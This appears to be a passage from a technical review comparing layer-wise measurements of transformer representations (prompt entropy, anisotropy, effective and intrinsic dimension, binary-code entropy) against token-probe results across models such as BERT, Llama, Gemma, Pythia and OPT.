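Many decoders begin every text with the same marker token. Because of the causal mask, the marker's vector is also the same for every text, so the vector that produces the dip contains no information about the text. Without a marker, the first position's vector can depend only on the text's first token. In either case, the dip provides almost no evidence about whether the other positions have kept their tokens.

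Entropy rises again in the late layers mainly because the other vectors get longer and catch up with the first. In Gemma 7B, entropy dips because the other vectors shrink rather than because the first gets longer, but the curve has the same shape. But in Zhao and colleagues' reconstruction experiments, recovery fell in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and rose in those of Gemma-7B. Models with similar entropy curves can therefore differ in whether recovery rises or falls.

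The dip may also be much smaller in the vectors that each layer works on. When Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points within each layer of a transformer, it dropped markedly only after the model added a step's output to the running sum. The normalised vectors that go into attention often showed only mild compression. A long first vector would explain this, since normalisation gives all the vectors similar lengths. In the three-vector example, normalisation would restore the entropy to log 3.

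### Why does BERT have no dip?

Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. They found a similar dip in AIM, an image model that predicts patches of a picture in order, but not in four image models trained in other ways. However, AIM's training also largely restricts attention to earlier patches, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prediction objective from the effect of restricted attention.

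A simpler possible explanation for BERT is that, like RoBERTa-large, it normalises after each step, so none of its vectors can become hundreds of times longer than the rest. Pythia and OPT-2.7b normalise before each step and have no such limit. This can't be the whole explanation, because several image models without a dip also normalise before each step.

The same problem affects *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023), which covers both model families in Wang and colleagues' layer comparison. It measures anisotropy, the share of the vectors' total variance that lies along the strongest direction. In decoders including OPT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Falcon, this share follows a bell-shaped curve, peaking in the middle layers. In the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, it is fairly even across layers.

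A peak in anisotropy corresponds to a dip in entropy, because the vectors are less evenly spread. The anisotropy curves therefore don't confirm an inverted U in entropy, although the OPT curve, unlike RoBERTa's, looks as if it does. If anisotropy destroyed token information, OPT's middle layers should be the hardest to decode, but Wang and colleagues found them the easiest.

All three encoders normalise after each step, and nearly all the decoders normalise before it. Unlike the other OPT models, OPT-350m normalises afterwards. If its anisotropy curve is bell-shaped like theirs, the placement of normalisation probably isn't the cause of that shape.

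### How many directions do the vectors use?

Li and Subramani measured effective dimension, the fraction of principal components needed to account for a given share of the variance, from 50% to 95%. (Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance each one captures.) They found two patterns:

- In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, effective dimension collapses in the middle layers, where very few components account for even 95% of the variance. It expands again in the last few layers.
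- In BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, it declines gradually, with no single bottleneck.

The collapse coincides with very large activations, and a few very long vectors are enough to cause it. If one word in 25 has a vector 1,000 times as long as the others, and these long vectors all point in the same direction, that direction accounts for more than 99.99% of the variance, however varied the remaining words are.

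Llama's gradual decline seems to conflict with the near-zero entropy that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, probably because the two studies measured different positions. Li and Subramani collected vectors only at the words they probed, while the entropy calculation includes the opening marker. The Llama and Gemma tokenisers add this marker by default, but those of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 don't, so in those three models a sentence's first word sits in the first position and could receive the long vector itself. OLMo-2 fits this explanation less well, because its tokeniser adds no marker either. However, the model normalises each step's output before adding it to the sum, which may stop such long vectors from forming.

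The collapse has little visible effect on how well a probe can identify words. In Li and Subramani's tests on GPT-2 and Pythia, the probe's accuracy at identifying a word's dictionary form declines smoothly through the middle layers and keeps falling near the end as the dimension expands. The collapse does seem to affect steering, which means adding a vector to a representation to change a property such as a word's tense. They report that steering is less effective in strongly compressed layers even though probe accuracy remains high.

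### Another kind of dimension peaks in the middle

Effective dimension counts the straight directions in which the vectors vary, while intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways they vary locally. Points on a circle, for example, have an effective dimension of two but an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number is enough to locate each point.

Razzhigaev and colleagues estimate it from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. Call the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller μ. If the vectors fill d dimensions evenly at small scales, the fraction of vectors with a ratio of at most μ is

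F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The median ratio is then 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension and about 1.07 in ten. A few very long vectors hardly affect the estimate, because each vector contributes just one ratio. Razzhigaev and colleagues report the estimate averaged over all layers, which rises early in training and later falls, so their results don't show how it changes with depth.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension across layers in five language models and three datasets. They found a central phase in which it is high. Representations in this phase are the first that transfer well to other tasks, and those from one model can predict those from another. Models in which the phase begins earlier tend to be better at language modelling. Rizwan and colleagues cite Valeriani and colleagues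 (2023) as showing that intrinsic dimension varies systematically with depth.

Intrinsic dimension can be high at about the same depth at which entropy is low, because a few enormous vectors can dominate the total variance while the rest form a complicated cloud. Neither measures token information. Shuffling the vectors among the tokens would leave intrinsic dimension, entropy, effective dimension and anisotropy unchanged.

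A different kind of entropy comes closer to measuring information about the text. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 3.2-1B's vectors at one position in 262,144 passages. For each layer and position, they trained a network to compress the vectors into strings of bits and rebuild the vectors from those strings, with a penalty for correlation between bits. They then estimated entropy from how often each bit was 1.

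This estimate rises with depth. It also rises with the number of preceding tokens until it levels off, which takes more tokens in deeper layers. Cho and colleagues infer that each layer adds information about the context.

In principle, entropy can measure whole-text information, because the text so far fully determines the vector, so the vector's exact entropy equals its information about that text. But the injectivity theorem implies that, for a model like Llama, this exact entropy stops rising once attention has first brought in the earlier tokens. The later increase in the estimate must therefore reflect how many bits the network needs to rebuild the vectors. The estimate also fell when Cho and colleagues added more worked examples to a prompt, which is another sign that it doesn't simply measure how much text the vector identifies.

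| Measurement | What a high value means | Shape over depth in decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | One text's vectors spread evenly over many directions | Dip in the middle |
| Effective dimension | Many directions are needed to cover most of the variance | Sharp dip in some models, gradual decline in others |
| Anisotropy | One direction holds most of the variance | Peak in the middle |
| Intrinsic dimension | Nearby vectors differ in many independent ways | Peak in the middle |
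| Entropy of binary codes | Vectors at one position take many bits to encode | Rise |

### Do entropy and token probes dip together?

Rizwan and colleagues compared prompt entropy with their token probes in the same models. Entropy falls towards the middle layers and then rises. The probes identify the input token least accurately at 40% to 60% of the depth, around where entropy reaches its low point and starts to rise again. On its own, this overlap would suggest that compression makes tokens harder to read.

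One of their two text-embedding models, KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, is a counterexample. It is a version of Gemma 3 in which every position can draw on the whole text. Its entropy stays roughly constant with depth, yet its token probes show a similar dip. In Pythia, entropy dips deeply, but Li and Subramani's word probes show no dip. Either measurement can therefore dip without the other, although the Pythia probes tested for dictionary forms, not exact tokens.

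We can't attribute KaLM's flat entropy to full attention, because its training also differs from Gemma's. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions adapted to use full attention. The version with only unsupervised training had higher entropy than the original, and the one with additional supervised training had lower entropy, so the attention mask can't be the only influence.

Rizwan and colleagues also dispute that the low-entropy layers represent texts best. In their tests on the same benchmark, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dipped in the middle layers and were usually highest in one of the last few layers, though not always the very last. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks on larger decoders. The best scores came from between 25% and 75% of the depth and were 10% to 20% higher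 than those from early or late layers.

Differences in models and tasks may explain some of this disagreement. Rizwan and colleagues tested newer models and included retrieval, which isn't among the 32 tasks. The mid-depth peak in task scores is the one result in *Layer by Layer* that resembles OPT-2.7b's curve, but even that is not a safe generalisation about decoders until someone runs both sets of tasks on the same models.
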